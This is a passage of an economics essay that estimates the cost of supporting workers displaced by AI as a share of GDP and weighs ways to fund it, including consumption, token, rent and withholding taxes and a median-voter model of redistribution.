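Cash can cover basic needs if it keeps up with the price of necessities. It can also replace a former income, at least for people with a wage record, but a legislature would have to make up an income figure for new graduates who have no such record. A constant share of national income is harder to promise but no harder to define. A law can tie payments to national income, or people can own assets whose returns grow with the economy.

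Compensation cannot fully replace what a job provided. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that, unless attitudes to work change, subsidising jobs may do more good than handing out money, and the Bangladesh experiment supports them. A subsidised job could give the assessor a reason to get up and perhaps some standing with her family. It would not restore her leverage, because an employer who keeps her on only for the subsidy loses little if she walks out.

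Although $20,000 a year is better than what the weavers got, it would not compensate her by the Kaldor-Hicks standard. An estimate of what it costs to "support" everyone displaced could therefore be based on a $20,000 floor, a $60,000 salary or a payment that triples in twenty years. An economy that can easily afford one of these may not be able to afford the others.

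## Estimate the cost of supporting everyone displaced

Keeping the assessor fed and housed costs $20,000 a year, and matching her old salary costs $60,000. To price support for everyone in her position, a government has to decide how many people it will pay, how much each will get, and which existing payments the new one will replace. Dividing the total by GDP gives the *cost share*:

cost share = (people supported × yearly benefit − existing transfers replaced) ÷ GDP

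Stating the cost as a share of GDP is more informative than stating it in dollars, because $4 trillion, a heavy burden on today's American economy, would be a light one if the economy were ten times larger. The share doesn't show how a government would raise the money, which depends on what it can tax.

### The bill in today's economy

This estimate starts with Ryan Bourne's figure of $1,000 a month. The United States had about 341.8 million residents in July 2025 (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026), so paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $4.1 trillion. GDP in 2025 was $30.8 trillion, the sum of the four quarters in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED series *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions*. If the payments replaced no existing spending, they would cost about 13% of GDP.

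The assessor can't live on $12,000. The fact sheet *United States* reports that 21.5% of the population is under 18, which leaves about 268 million adults. Giving each of them the $20,000 floor would cost $5.4 trillion, or 17% of GDP, with nothing extra for children.

Replacing everyone's pay would cost much more. In 2025, employers' spending on workers, including wages, health insurance and pension contributions, was 50.9% of gross domestic income, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*. (Gross domestic income measures the same economy as GDP, but adds up what people and firms earn instead of what they produce.) If self-employed people's earnings from work add about four percentage points, replacing all pay would cost about 55% of GDP, or nearly $17 trillion a year. Estimates of labour's share closer to 60%, like the one Kulveit and colleagues give, usually come from treating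 self-employment differently or dividing by a total smaller than GDP.

A government could save money by replacing only wages and salaries, which were 42.8% of gross domestic income in 2024 (FRED). But a displaced assessor would then have to buy the health insurance that her employer used to provide.

### Why published estimates differ

Bourne told Semafor that $1,000 a month for every American would cost $3.7 trillion, half of the federal budget. That is $400 billion less than the figure above for what sounds like the same policy. He didn't show his calculation, but $3.7 trillion would cover about 308 million people. He may have used an old population figure, since the 2010 census counted 308.7 million, or he may have left out some residents, such as non-citizens. His argument still holds in either case, because covering all residents would cost more than he said.

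Eligibility can change the total by much more than this. During the 2026 midterm campaign, Donald Trump promised $5,000 cheques to adult citizens, which would cost more than $1 trillion, according to reporter.gr's *Το δημοσιονομικό έλλειμμα των ΗΠΑ εκτινάσσεται σχεδόν στα $2 τρισ*, a Greek article that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Sending the same cheque to every resident would cost $1.7 trillion. Including people in other countries who lose work to American AI systems would raise the total further.

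Some estimates start from a share of GDP. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) sets a basic income at 11% of GDP, following a 2019 estimate by the UBI Center. In the 2025 economy, that would be $3.4 trillion, or about $9,900 for each resident.

Estimates also differ in which existing spending they subtract. About 18% of Americans are 65 or over. If all of them already get at least $12,000 a year from Social Security, and the new payment replaces $12,000 of it, the government saves about $740 billion and the cost share falls from 13% to just under 11%.

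Scrapping federal health insurance subsidies would save even more, but it would leave many sick people worse off than before the benefit began, because they would have to buy their own insurance out of $1,000 a month. The subsidies cost 7.4% of GDP in 2026, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects them to reach 8.4% in 2036. Scrapping them would pay for more than half of a $12,000 annual benefit.

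The gross cost of payments can also exceed their net cost. Suppose the assessor's neighbour still earns $60,000, receives the $12,000, and pays $12,000 more in taxes. He is no better or worse off, but the gross total still counts his payment. Supporters of basic income often complain, with some justice, that gross totals exaggerate its cost for this reason. Their complaint mostly doesn't apply here, because if nearly everyone has lost their job, there are few people like him to tax.

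### What growth does to the cost

If the number of recipients stays the same, the cost share changes at a rate that depends on how fast the benefit grows and how fast the economy does:

cost share after *t* years = starting share × ((1 + benefit growth) ÷ (1 + GDP growth))^*t*

The growth rates of the benefit and the economy must both be real or both be nominal. Suppose the benefit only keeps up with prices, so its real growth is zero, while the economy grows by 10% a year in real terms. After ten years, the starting share of 13% is multiplied by (1 ÷ 1.10)^10, or 0.386, and falls to 5.0%.

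| Support | Cost share today | After ten years of 2% growth | After ten years of 10% growth | After ten years of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 for every resident, fixed in real terms | 13% | 10.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| $20,000 for every adult, fixed in real terms | 17% | 13.9% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| All of today's pay, fixed in real terms | 55% | 45.1% | 21.2% | 4.0% |
| $12,000 for every resident, rising with GDP | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |

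The third row is the abundance argument at its most impressive. An economy that grew by 30% a year for a decade could give every worker in America their old pay, for no work, at a cost of 4% of GDP. At ordinary growth rates the same promise would still take 45% of GDP after ten years. (Population growth makes the fixed payments slightly dearer. At the 0.5% a year that the U.S. Census Bureau recorded most recently, the 10.7% would be 11.2%.)

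In the last row, the benefit rises as fast as GDP, so the fraction in the formula is always 1 and support costs 13% of GDP however rich the country becomes. Anyone who claims that AI will make support cheap is therefore assuming that the benefit will grow more slowly than the economy.

The cost of a fixed universal payment falls as a share of GDP because people living on it fall further behind everyone else. American GDP per resident is now about $90,000, and after ten years of 30% annual growth it would be about $1.2 million. The assessor's $12,000 would drop from 13% of GDP per resident to 1%, and because everybody gets the payment, its total cost would drop from 13% of GDP to 1% too. This may be acceptable to someone who cares only whether she can eat and keep warm, but not to someone who thinks she should keep a constant share of the economy, since growth doesn't reduce the share of GDP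 needed to meet that standard.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, warn that a basic income fixed in dollars would soon become insignificant in a growing economy. They suggest tying it to total output or to the amount of capital. They also expect the owners of capital to lobby for a benefit that grows more slowly than their own income. In the table, the difference between a price-linked benefit and a GDP-linked one is 8% of GDP a year after ten years of 10% growth, which suggests how much money the owners would have at stake.

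A benefit fixed in dollars gets cheaper relative to GDP even without AI. Budget projections from CRFB (2026), a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, imply that the American economy will grow by about 4% a year before adjusting for inflation. At that rate, the cost of a fixed $12,000 payment would fall from 13% of GDP to 8.8% in ten years. A good part of that saving would come from inflation, which reduces what the payment can buy. Prices rose by 3.6% in the year to September 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026). If they kept rising at that rate for ten years, the payment would be worth about $8,400 in today's money.

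Tying the benefit to capital income has the opposite effect on the budget. If capital now earns about 45% of GDP, a benefit worth 13% of GDP equals 29% of capital income. If machines did all the work, capital would earn nearly all of GDP, so a benefit fixed at 29% of capital income would grow to nearly 29% of GDP.

One compromise is to let the benefit grow at half the rate of the economy. With 30% economic growth, the payment would grow by 15% a year and reach about $48,500 after ten years, while its cost would still fall from 13% to 3.8% of GDP. With 10% growth, the payment would reach $19,500 and cost 8.2% of GDP. Recipients would keep falling behind the average, but they would get steadily richer, unlike the weavers or people on a frozen benefit.

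### How fast could an AI economy grow?

American output is not yet growing nearly this fast. It rose at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), though one strong quarter is weak evidence of how fast it will grow over the next ten years.

Serious forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary widely. Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, expected AI to add only about 1% to 1.6% to American GDP in total over a decade. Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2023 that widespread adoption could add nearly 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that he could imagine an economy growing by 10% a year while 20% of people had no job. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from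 AI automation*, found growth of around 30% a year plausible if AI could broadly substitute for human labour, but thought high confidence in it was unjustified.

Growth at either of the two lower forecasts would make the benefit only slightly more affordable. If AI added Acemoglu's upper figure to ordinary growth of 2%, the cost of the $12,000 benefit would fall to 10.5% of GDP after ten years. With Goldman's figure, it would fall to about 9.2%. The abundance argument holds only if growth is close to Amodei's forecast or higher.

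The main argument for slow growth is that work only people can do will become a bottleneck. Suppose AI does 80% of the work in the economy for free, but people must still do the other 20%, and products need both kinds of work in fixed proportions. If everybody moves to the remaining tasks, output can rise fivefold but no further. Spread over twenty years, that is about 8% growth a year, which is very fast by historical standards but far below 30%. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that work that is hard to mechanise takes up a growing share of a society's spending. Nayebi builds it into a model in which tasks such as care and oversight stay important however good machines become at everything else.

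In the same model, if the government continues to capture about 15% of the income from AI, AI must become roughly 5.6 times as productive at automatable tasks as earlier automation was before it can fund a transfer of 11% of GDP. For a transfer of 5% of GDP, it must be 3.3 times as productive. The required productivity scales with the size of the transfer to the power 0.66, so doubling the transfer requires about 1.6 times the productivity. Nayebi presents this as a stress test, not a forecast, and assumes that AI creates no new kinds of work.

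However, the bottleneck argument also implies that fewer people would need support. If growth is slow because the economy still needs people for the remaining tasks, those tasks are jobs, and by the same logic they should pay well. Growiec and colleagues find the same thing when they model an economy with some tasks that only people can do. In their model, AI's share of income eventually dwindles, and nearly all income goes to people and physical capital. But the assessor might not be able to do the jobs that remain. For example, she may not make a good nurse at 48.

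So slow growth and full displacement can occur together only if something other than human work limits growth, which is quite possible. In the scenario where AI can do every essential task, Growiec and colleagues expect growth to depend on how quickly people and machines can build physical capital, particularly computing hardware and robots. Growth would probably still accelerate, but a shortage of chips, power stations or permits could hold it to perhaps 5% a year for a long time, while leaving very little for people to do. At 5%, replacing all of today's pay would still cost 34% of GDP after ten years. I would make this the central scenario in any official estimate, because it is the one in which the bill is large and lasting.

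### When jobs go before output grows

Ten-year averages also don't show that displacement can come before growth. Replacing the assessor cuts the insurer's costs, but it doesn't by itself raise the country's output. In past waves of automation, much of the gain came later, when displaced workers produced something else. If the assessor finds no other work, that gain doesn't happen, and growth has to come from building more machines, which takes time. Growiec and colleagues list other reasons for delay: firms adopt new technology slowly, must invest more before it pays off, and often become less productive while they reorganise.

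Suppose another ten million Americans lose their jobs each year for five years, and the government pays each of them $60,000, the assessor's old salary. The economy starts at $30.8 trillion and grows by 2% a year in one scenario and 15% in the other.

| Year | People supported | Yearly cost | Cost share if GDP grows by 2% | Cost share if GDP grows by 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | $0.6 trillion | 1.9% | 1.7% |
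| 2 | 20 million | $1.2 trillion | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 30 million | $1.8 trillion | 5.5% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 40 million | $2.4 trillion | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 50 million | $3.0 trillion | 8.8% | 4.8% |

Now suppose the boom comes, but not until year six. Five years of 15% growth would cut the cost share from 8.8% to 4.4% by year ten, if nobody else loses a job. But the government would already have had to find $9 trillion in the first five years, before the boom began. An analyst who looked only at the start and end of the decade would miss this, because growth would average about 8% a year and the promise would look comfortably affordable.

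The American government could borrow the money. Britain borrowed to pay the slave owners and again to buy out the Irish landlords, and borrowing against future growth is sensible if that growth is coming. But the American government already has $32 trillion of debt held by the public and a yearly deficit of almost $2 trillion, according to reporter.gr, and rising interest rates are making that debt more expensive. Lenders would also have to believe in the boom before seeing it. If they doubted it, the government would have to cut the payments or raise taxes in an ordinary economy, while losing the taxes that fifty million people used to pay on their wages.

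The gap may be shorter than this. A firm that hasn't worked out how to use AI has little reason to dismiss anyone, so the delays that hold back output should hold back job losses too. But firms can stop hiring well before they reorganise, and the payroll data on young workers in exposed occupations seem at least consistent with that. I'd guess that a gap of a few years is more likely than not, because I doubt job losses and output growth would keep the same pace when firms can cut jobs just by not hiring but need factories to raise output.

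### What AI makes cheap and what stays scarce

The calculations so far have assumed that $20,000 will keep buying the same necessities, but AI could make it buy more. Much of what people pay for is other people's time, and AI may provide the equivalent of a lawyer's letter, a tutor's hour or a doctor's first opinion at a very low price. Better robots would also lower the price of goods and of the labour needed to build a house. If these were the only changes, the assessor could live better each year on the same benefit.

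Robots can't create more land within walking distance of someone's family. Land and minerals are limited, and energy is limited for years at a time because power stations take a long time to build. Places that people compete to live in stay scarce even in a country with plenty of empty land. When the rich have more money and everything else is cheap, they can spend more on those places. A basic income of $1,000 a month for everyone in a city may also push up rents if nobody builds more homes.

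Korinek and Stiglitz took this worry further in their 2017 paper. Machines need resources too, and whoever owns the resources will sell to the highest bidder. As AI systems become better at turning energy and land into valuable output, the firms running them can afford to bid more. Meanwhile, competition from the same machines pushes wages down. A person who lives on her wages could then buy less food and heat every year, even as the economy grew. Korinek and Stiglitz compare this to Thomas Malthus's theory that population would always grow until it used up any surplus over subsistence, except that in their version the growing population is made up of machines.

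Suppose a household uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year at 15 cents each, which costs $1,500. If an AI company can turn one kilowatt-hour into work worth a dollar, it can afford to pay almost a dollar for it. At that price, the household's bill would be close to $10,000, half of the assessor's floor, for the same amount of electricity.

There are several good replies to this. Generating a kilowatt-hour costs far less than a dollar, so at that price investors would rush to build generators, possibly using robots, and the price should fall back towards the cost of new supply. Data centres also don't need to be where people most want to live. City rents are high partly because cities are where the jobs are, so someone who no longer commutes could move somewhere cheap, although she might not want to leave her friends. Finally, high prices for land and energy are income for whoever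 owns them, so society can still afford to support her if it taxes or shares that income. Korinek and Stiglitz themselves think redistribution could prevent the grim outcome.

I find the reply about new supply fairly convincing for energy in the long run, but much less so for the next decade or for land. It also depends on demand levelling off, and an economy growing by 30% a year might use all the power from each new station as soon as it opened. The last reply works only if people own the resources or can tax those who do. Growiec and colleagues describe a more distant scenario in which AI systems hold property and compete with people for energy, land and minerals, so people would not receive the income from higher prices.

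American drivers were paying 42% more for petrol in autumn 2026. Daily Sabah attributes this to the war with Iran, so it isn't evidence that machines are outbidding people, but it does show how quickly the price of a necessity can rise faster than the general price index.

### The cost share with dearer housing and energy

Suppose the assessor spends $8,000 of her $20,000 on housing, $2,000 on energy, and $10,000 on food, medical care and everything else. Over ten years, the inflation-adjusted prices of housing and energy double, while the prices of everything else halve. Housing and energy now cost her $20,000 and the rest costs $5,000, so she needs $25,000. If the law ties her benefit to a general price index, she still gets $20,000. She is short by a fifth of what she needs, even though half of her shopping has become much cheaper.

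To keep up with her actual costs, the government would have to pay the $25,000. If the economy grew by only 2% a year, the share of the economy needed to support all adults at that level would rise from 17% to 17.4% over the decade.

Support could cost more if the prices of scarce goods such as land and energy rise as fast as the whole economy, which might happen if people spend a constant share of their growing budgets on them. The table compares the three cases for an income floor that pays every adult the cost of a fixed set of necessities.

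| Prices over ten years | Cost share after 10% growth a year | Cost share after 30% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| No change in real terms | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Housing and energy double, the rest halves | 8.2% | 1.5% |
| Housing and energy rise as fast as GDP, the rest halves | 10.1% | 8.8% |

In the bottom row, tripling the growth rate barely reduces the cost share. Half of the original budget went on housing and energy, and if their prices rise with GDP, that half behaves like a benefit indexed to GDP, so the cost share can't fall below 8.5% however fast the economy grows. By the end of the 30% scenario, the government would be paying each adult about $143,000 a year in today's money, nearly all of it for the same housing and energy as at the start.

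That is an extreme assumption, and I doubt the prices of housing and energy would rise fourteenfold when robots could build both. Even then, the floor would cost 9% of GDP, compared with 17% today. So a rich AI economy could probably afford to keep the assessor housed and fed in most of these cases, provided that it gets through the early years and her benefit follows the prices she pays. A promise of $20,000 linked to a general price index will look cheaper in every budget, but it may not cover her rent.

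## Find the tax revenue to pay for it

Paying every American adult the $20,000 floor would cost 17% of GDP in today's economy, while all American taxes raise about 25%. Much of that revenue comes from wages. When the insurer replaces the assessor, the government loses the income and payroll taxes on her $60,000 just as it has to start supporting her. It can tax the insurer's extra profit instead, but most governments take a smaller share of profits than of pay.

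### How much a tax on wages can raise

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, work out the most that a government could ever collect from wages, as a share of the economy's output:

maximum labour-tax revenue ÷ output = (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 + *e*(1 − *a*))

Here *a* is capital's share of income, so 1 − *a* is the labour share. The elasticity *e* measures how strongly take-home pay affects how much people work. If *e* is 0.5, people work about 5% less when their take-home pay falls by 10%. The top of the fraction limits revenue to the whole wage bill, and the bottom allows for people working less as the tax rises.

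| Capital's share of income | Tax rate on wages that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 70% | 87% | 26% |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5% |

These figures are upper limits, since nobody recommends taxing wages at 75%. In the last row, a government that took 95% of everyone's pay would still collect less than 13% of GDP, which is what giving every resident $12,000 would cost today. The formula treats the stock of capital as fixed and gives everyone the same elasticity, so the exact figures matter less than the direction in which they move.

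Tax revenue can rise in dollars even as it falls as a share of output. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell to 10%, the total wage bill would be larger than now, and revenue equal to 9.5% of output would easily pay for an income floor fixed in real terms. Korinek and Lockwood accept this. The shrinking tax base is therefore most dangerous in the slow-growth scenario, or if the benefit rises with GDP.

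### Taxing what people buy

While people are still the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood would shift taxation from wages to consumption. A 25% tax on purchases has the same effect as taking 20% of all wages and 20% of everyone's existing wealth, because $100 from either source then buys $80 worth of goods. So an AI company's founder, who may have hardly any salary, pays the tax whenever he spends his fortune.

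A consumption tax also does less damage than a tax on investment returns. Suppose someone saves $100 for thirty years at 5%. Without tax, it grows to $432. If the government takes 40% of the return each year, it grows to only $243, which is 44% less. Over ten years, the same tax would reduce the total by only 17%. A tax on returns therefore takes a larger share the longer people save, whereas a constant consumption tax takes the same share whenever they spend. This is the main reason many economists would not tax the *normal return*, which is the return just high enough to make an investment worthwhile.

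Replacing every existing American tax with a tax on consumption would require a rate of about 37.5%, since consumption is roughly two-thirds of income. The $20,000 floor would add about 25 percentage points. The assessor would pay this tax too, so at 37.5% her $20,000 would buy only about $14,500 worth of goods. For her to buy $20,000 worth, the government would have to give her $27,500 and collect $7,500 back when she spends it. Her savings would also lose buying power, even though she had already paid tax on some of the wages she saved. The scheme still favours people with little money, because everyone gets the same payment while heavy spenders pay far more tax.

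In the model, once nobody works for pay, the best policy is to keep raising the consumption tax until everyone consumes the same amount. Korinek and Lockwood don't offer this as practical advice. Long before the tax got that high, people would evade it or do more things for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Different rates on different goods could limit some of this avoidance. If the consumption tax still can't go high enough, a tax on ordinary investment returns becomes worthwhile even though it slows growth.

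In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, the economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025) says an earlier draft of their paper exaggerated how new this would be. He points out that most rich countries already have a value-added tax (VAT), and that the American income tax exempts so much saving that for most households it resembles a consumption tax. He also doubts that fine-tuning the rates would be worth the trouble. Korinek and Lockwood concede much of this in the published version.

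His larger objection is to spending the money on a permanent basic income, which he suspects would do little to help people adjust to life without work. He would rather subsidise work, including meaningful work that is unpaid today. Korinek and Lockwood cite a result that making payments conditional on work is justified only if work benefits other people, or benefits the worker in ways she doesn't recognise. The refugees in Bangladesh who gave up cash to keep working clearly recognised the benefits, so their choice is a weak argument for cutting off the assessor's income if she declines a subsidised job.

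### Tokens and robots

Politicians and executives have mostly proposed taxing AI itself. AI companies usually charge by the *token*, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal tax on each token, and Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed a 10% surcharge on token bills, about the rate of employers' payroll tax. Dario Amodei suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) collects these proposals and the objections to them.

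Korinek and Lockwood argue that whether a token tax is sensible depends on who uses the tokens. If the assessor pays for an AI tutor, a tax on her subscription is an ordinary consumption tax. If her old insurer uses AI to settle claims, the tax falls on production and can make the insurer choose a worse method. Suppose the AI costs $1,800 a year and older software would do the same job for $2,000. A 20% token tax raises the cost of the AI to $2,160, so the insurer goes back to the older software. This wastes $200 and raises no revenue. A VAT avoids this problem by letting businesses reclaim the tax they pay on their inputs, and a token tax could do the same.

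One respectable argument for taxing business use anyway is that, if redistribution is costly, a tax on machines that replace workers may steer companies towards tools that make workers more productive. Korinek has made this argument elsewhere with Joseph Stiglitz. But it loses its force once most work has little market value, which is when the country would most need the revenue.

A fixed charge per token has practical problems too. Dave Friedman, replying to Cuban, pointed out that AI companies design the software that divides text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. He also said token prices were falling roughly 200-fold a year. At that rate, a charge that started at 10% of the price would be 20 times the price a year later. Weinberg's surcharge avoids both problems because it is a percentage of the bill, though its revenue would fall if total spending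 on tokens fell.

Spending on AI tokens might shrink relative to the economy. Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to reduce inequality considerably at first, perhaps more than a general capital tax, because so few people own AI companies. But its revenue would fall as income shifted from AI software to scarce hardware. Taxes on computing hardware or robots would capture more of that income, but they would also discourage people from building what growth depends on. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore use them only if the consumption tax reached its limit.

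### Taxing rents

A *rent* is a return above what was needed to bring about an investment or activity. Governments can tax rents heavily at any stage of the transition without discouraging useful activity. Land is the standard example, since taxing the value of a bare plot doesn't reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare-earth deposits and datasets that nobody can replicate. An AI company with little competition may also earn monopoly rents. Separating capital's rents from its normal returns had limited benefit while capital earned only about a third of output, but the benefit grows as capital's share rises.

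Rents are hard to distinguish from the profits of a successful gamble. Suppose ten AI companies each invest $1 billion, nine fail, and the tenth receives $12 billion. A 90% tax on the winner's $11 billion profit would still leave it with more than double its money, but the ten companies together would have put in $10 billion and got back $2.1 billion. If investors had expected that, none of the companies would have started.

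A *cash-flow tax* is designed to solve this problem. The government lets companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately, allows no deduction for interest, and pays refunds to companies that make losses. At a rate of 50%, the government would cover $5 billion of the original investment and later take $6 billion of the winner's receipts. Investors would put in $5 billion and receive $6 billion, the same 20% return as without the tax. However, the government would have to send cheques to failed AI companies, which voters may dislike.

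### If AI systems keep the output

A consumption tax raises little if people consume only a small part of what the economy produces. This could happen if a few owners already have everything they want and reinvest the rest of their income, or if AI systems acquire resources for their own purposes. In this last stage, Korinek and Lockwood think governments would have to tax AI-owned capital directly, including its normal return.

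They compare the problem to harvesting. The AI system owns all the capital and reinvests most of the output, and people live on what the government collects in tax. Taxing more now leaves less capital to grow and be taxed later. In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually put at around 4% a year. That tax rate doesn't depend on the AI's productivity or its goals.

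The 4% applies to the whole stock of capital, so it is a much heavier tax than 4% of profit. Suppose the AI system's capital grows from $100 trillion to $120 trillion in a year. The government takes $4.8 trillion, nearly a quarter of the growth, and leaves $115.2 trillion.

The simple version also assumes that people are fairly willing to postpone consumption when the return is high. If they are half as willing, the best rate in this example rises to about 11%, because they will be much richer later and an extra dollar is worth more to them now. At that rate, the government takes almost $13 trillion in the first year, but the capital grows by about 7% a year instead of 15%. After about fourteen years, the lower rate would bring in more money each year. A 48-year-old who needs support immediately might prefer the higher rate, even though her grandchildren would prefer the lower one.

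Weinzierl sees little difficulty in raising the revenue if people still control the AI, because capital taxes are already common, any lost growth would matter less in a very rich economy, and taxing the owners would help make the system seem legitimate to everyone else. If people don't control the AI, he asks why it would allow anyone to tax it. The harvesting model doesn't address this question, because it assumes that a government can collect the tax. If that assumption holds, the model is a useful guide to how much to tax AI-owned capital.

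### How productive AI would have to be

In Nayebi's stress test, AI can fund a given transfer at lower productivity if the government takes a larger share of AI income. He calls that share *public capture*, and it can come from taxes, licence fees or public ownership. He uses 14.5% as today's rate, which is the effective US federal tax rate on company profits.

| Public capture of AI income | AI productivity needed for a transfer of 11% of GDP | AI productivity needed for 5% of GDP |
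|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 5.6 times earlier automation | 3.3 times |
| One third | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |

Slightly more than doubling public capture therefore helps fund the 11% transfer as much as making AI about 75% more productive. Raising capture further helps less, and by the same formula, even if the government captured everything, AI would still have to be about 1.6 times as productive as earlier automation to fund the transfer.

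These thresholds assume that machines can do 42% of tasks, that this share never grows, and that running AI systems and complying with regulations uses up 60% of the gross income. The cost figure is largely a guess based on estimates of OpenAI's finances. Over the range of costs that Nayebi considers plausible, the 5.6 ranges from 4.8 to 7.6. The model also assumes that companies invest the same share of output however much the government takes, so higher public capture doesn't slow growth. This seems to understate how much high tax rates would slow growth, unless the government can confine the tax to rents.

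In this model, if more companies enter the AI market, profits fall and AI has to be more productive before the government can fund the transfer. But customers pay less, which helps the assessor directly if she buys what AI produces. The result is a reason not to rely on profit taxes alone, since a consumption tax still raises money when the gains go to customers. Nayebi says it is not an argument for monopoly.

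### When growth doesn't help the budget

A government's deficit can grow even when the economy is growing. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the 27 EU countries, whose governments take about 37% of labour income and 20% of capital income in tax. If €100 of income moves from workers to owners of capital, these governments lose about €17 in tax.

In the main scenario, machines take over another 5% of the tasks in private business and another 2.5% in public services such as schools and hospitals. Output rises by about 12%, but the labour share falls by about 4.5 percentage points. Multiplying that by the 17-point gap in tax rates gives a revenue loss of almost 0.8% of value added, a measure of output close to GDP. What happens to the deficit then depends on public services:

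- If public services grow as people demand more of them, the deficit rises by 0.87% of value added.
- If the government provides exactly the same services as before, the deficit falls by 1.54%. Private consumption would meanwhile grow by 17%, so schools and hospitals would fall behind everything else.

The government would break even if it limited growth in public services to 7.3%, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. Automating public services faster doesn't close this gap because, although it makes them cheaper, it also moves more income from workers to capital, and in most EU countries the government loses more in tax than it saves.

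In the model, cash benefits rise in line with the economy, which is the constant-share standard. If governments instead raised them only with inflation, spending on them would fall by about 2% of value added. That would more than cover the larger deficit and so reverse the result, but recipients would get less than under the constant-share standard.

A more serious limitation for anyone in the assessor's position is that everyone in the model who loses a task finds other work, so the deficit leaves out extra unemployment benefits and the tax lost from people without jobs. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their estimates too low. Full displacement would also be far larger than a 5% shift in tasks.

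Foreign ownership makes the deficit much worse. If foreign investors own all the new capital and pay tax only in their own countries, the deficit rises by 2.9% of value added, even if the government freezes public services. The profits leave the country, so the government can't tax them when the owners earn or spend them. If the government instead taxes the capital where companies use it, the deficit rises by only 0.8% of value added, or 0.2% if it also freezes public services.

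### Capital that can leave

An insurance assessor in Lisbon may lose her job to a model whose owners live in California. The Portuguese insurer pays them a licence fee and deducts it as a business expense, so the fee isn't counted as profit in Portugal. In Wossnig's simulation of a country that imports its AI, these fees amount to about an eighth of output, and taxes on companies, robots and tokens raise little from them. A digital services tax on what foreign companies earn from local customers does cover the fees, and so does a *withholding tax*, which the government collects before the payment leaves the country. This is one author's simulation and the size of the fees is assumed, but the accounting behind it is sound.

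A withholding tax on the insurer's fee is still a tax on production, which Korinek and Lockwood would normally avoid. Whether it does harm depends on how much of the fee is rent. If most of it is, the AI company is probably already charging as much as the insurer will pay, and would rather accept less than lose the customer. If the fee barely covers the company's costs, the company will raise its price or stop selling in Portugal.

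Countries that host the AI companies can tax the owners directly, but they risk driving investment away. Suppose investors can earn 8% after tax on a data centre abroad. If a country takes 20% of the return, a project there has to earn 10% before tax to match that, so the country loses projects that would earn 9%. A project that earns 30% because of a rare local advantage, such as cheap hydroelectric power, would still go ahead. Competition between countries therefore limits taxes on normal returns much more than taxes on rents from things that can't move.

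Some of the largest AI rents may come from software and patents, which a company can transfer to a subsidiary in a low-tax country without moving its staff. Nayebi warns that if governments compete for data centres and AI companies by offering low taxes, the public's share of AI profits could stay low even as those profits soar. Growiec and colleagues think capital taxes would often need international cooperation, because otherwise multinational companies would shift their profits to tax havens. A government acting alone could instead tax a company based on its sales in the country, since the company can't move its customers.

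Rich people seem less mobile than their companies' profits. Wossnig uses an estimate by Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues that each percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of very wealthy residents by about 2%. This loses some revenue, but little compared with what the tax would collect from those who stay.

The assessor's government could therefore start with a higher consumption tax, which it can collect without waiting for other countries to agree, and then tax land and other immobile rents. But a consumption tax may be one of the hardest to pass because nearly every voter would pay it, including people who still have jobs and pensioners who have already paid tax on their savings. A tax on AI companies, by contrast, appears to cost most voters nothing.

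## Check whether votes and welfare states have protected displaced workers

Nearly every voter would pay a consumption tax, but most might still vote for it if they got back more than they paid. The economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard modeled this idea with an income tax in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981). Everyone pays the same rate, the government shares out the revenue equally, and voters choose the rate by majority. Anyone with a below-average income gains. A few very high incomes pull the average up, so most voters are usually below it and should vote for more redistribution until higher taxes would discourage too much work.

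### Five voters and a tax

Suppose a country has five voters: a cleaner who earns $20,000, a driver on $40,000, the claims assessor on $60,000, a nurse on $80,000 and the insurer's owner on $300,000. The average is $100,000. Suppose also that every 10 percentage points of tax reduces everyone's earnings by 5% of their original level. At a tax rate of *t*, someone who originally earned *y* ends up with:

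(1 − *t*/2) × [(1 − *t*) × *y* + *t* × $100,000]

The assessor does best at a tax rate of 25%, which leaves her with $61,250. The cleaner and the driver want a higher rate, while the nurse and the owner want no tax. The assessor decides the vote because any proposal to change the rate from 25% loses three to two.

Now AI replaces the assessor, and her $60,000 goes to the owner. The average income before tax is still $100,000, but the middle voter is now the driver, who prefers a tax rate of 67%. The assessor earns nothing but receives about $44,000, nearly three-quarters of her old salary, even though the driver voted only in his own interest.

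The cleaner would do much worse if AI replaced her instead. The assessor would still be the middle voter, and the tax rate would stay at 25%. The cleaner's income, including her government payment, would fall from $35,000 to about $22,000. In this model, displacement leads to higher taxes only if it makes the middle voter poorer relative to the average.

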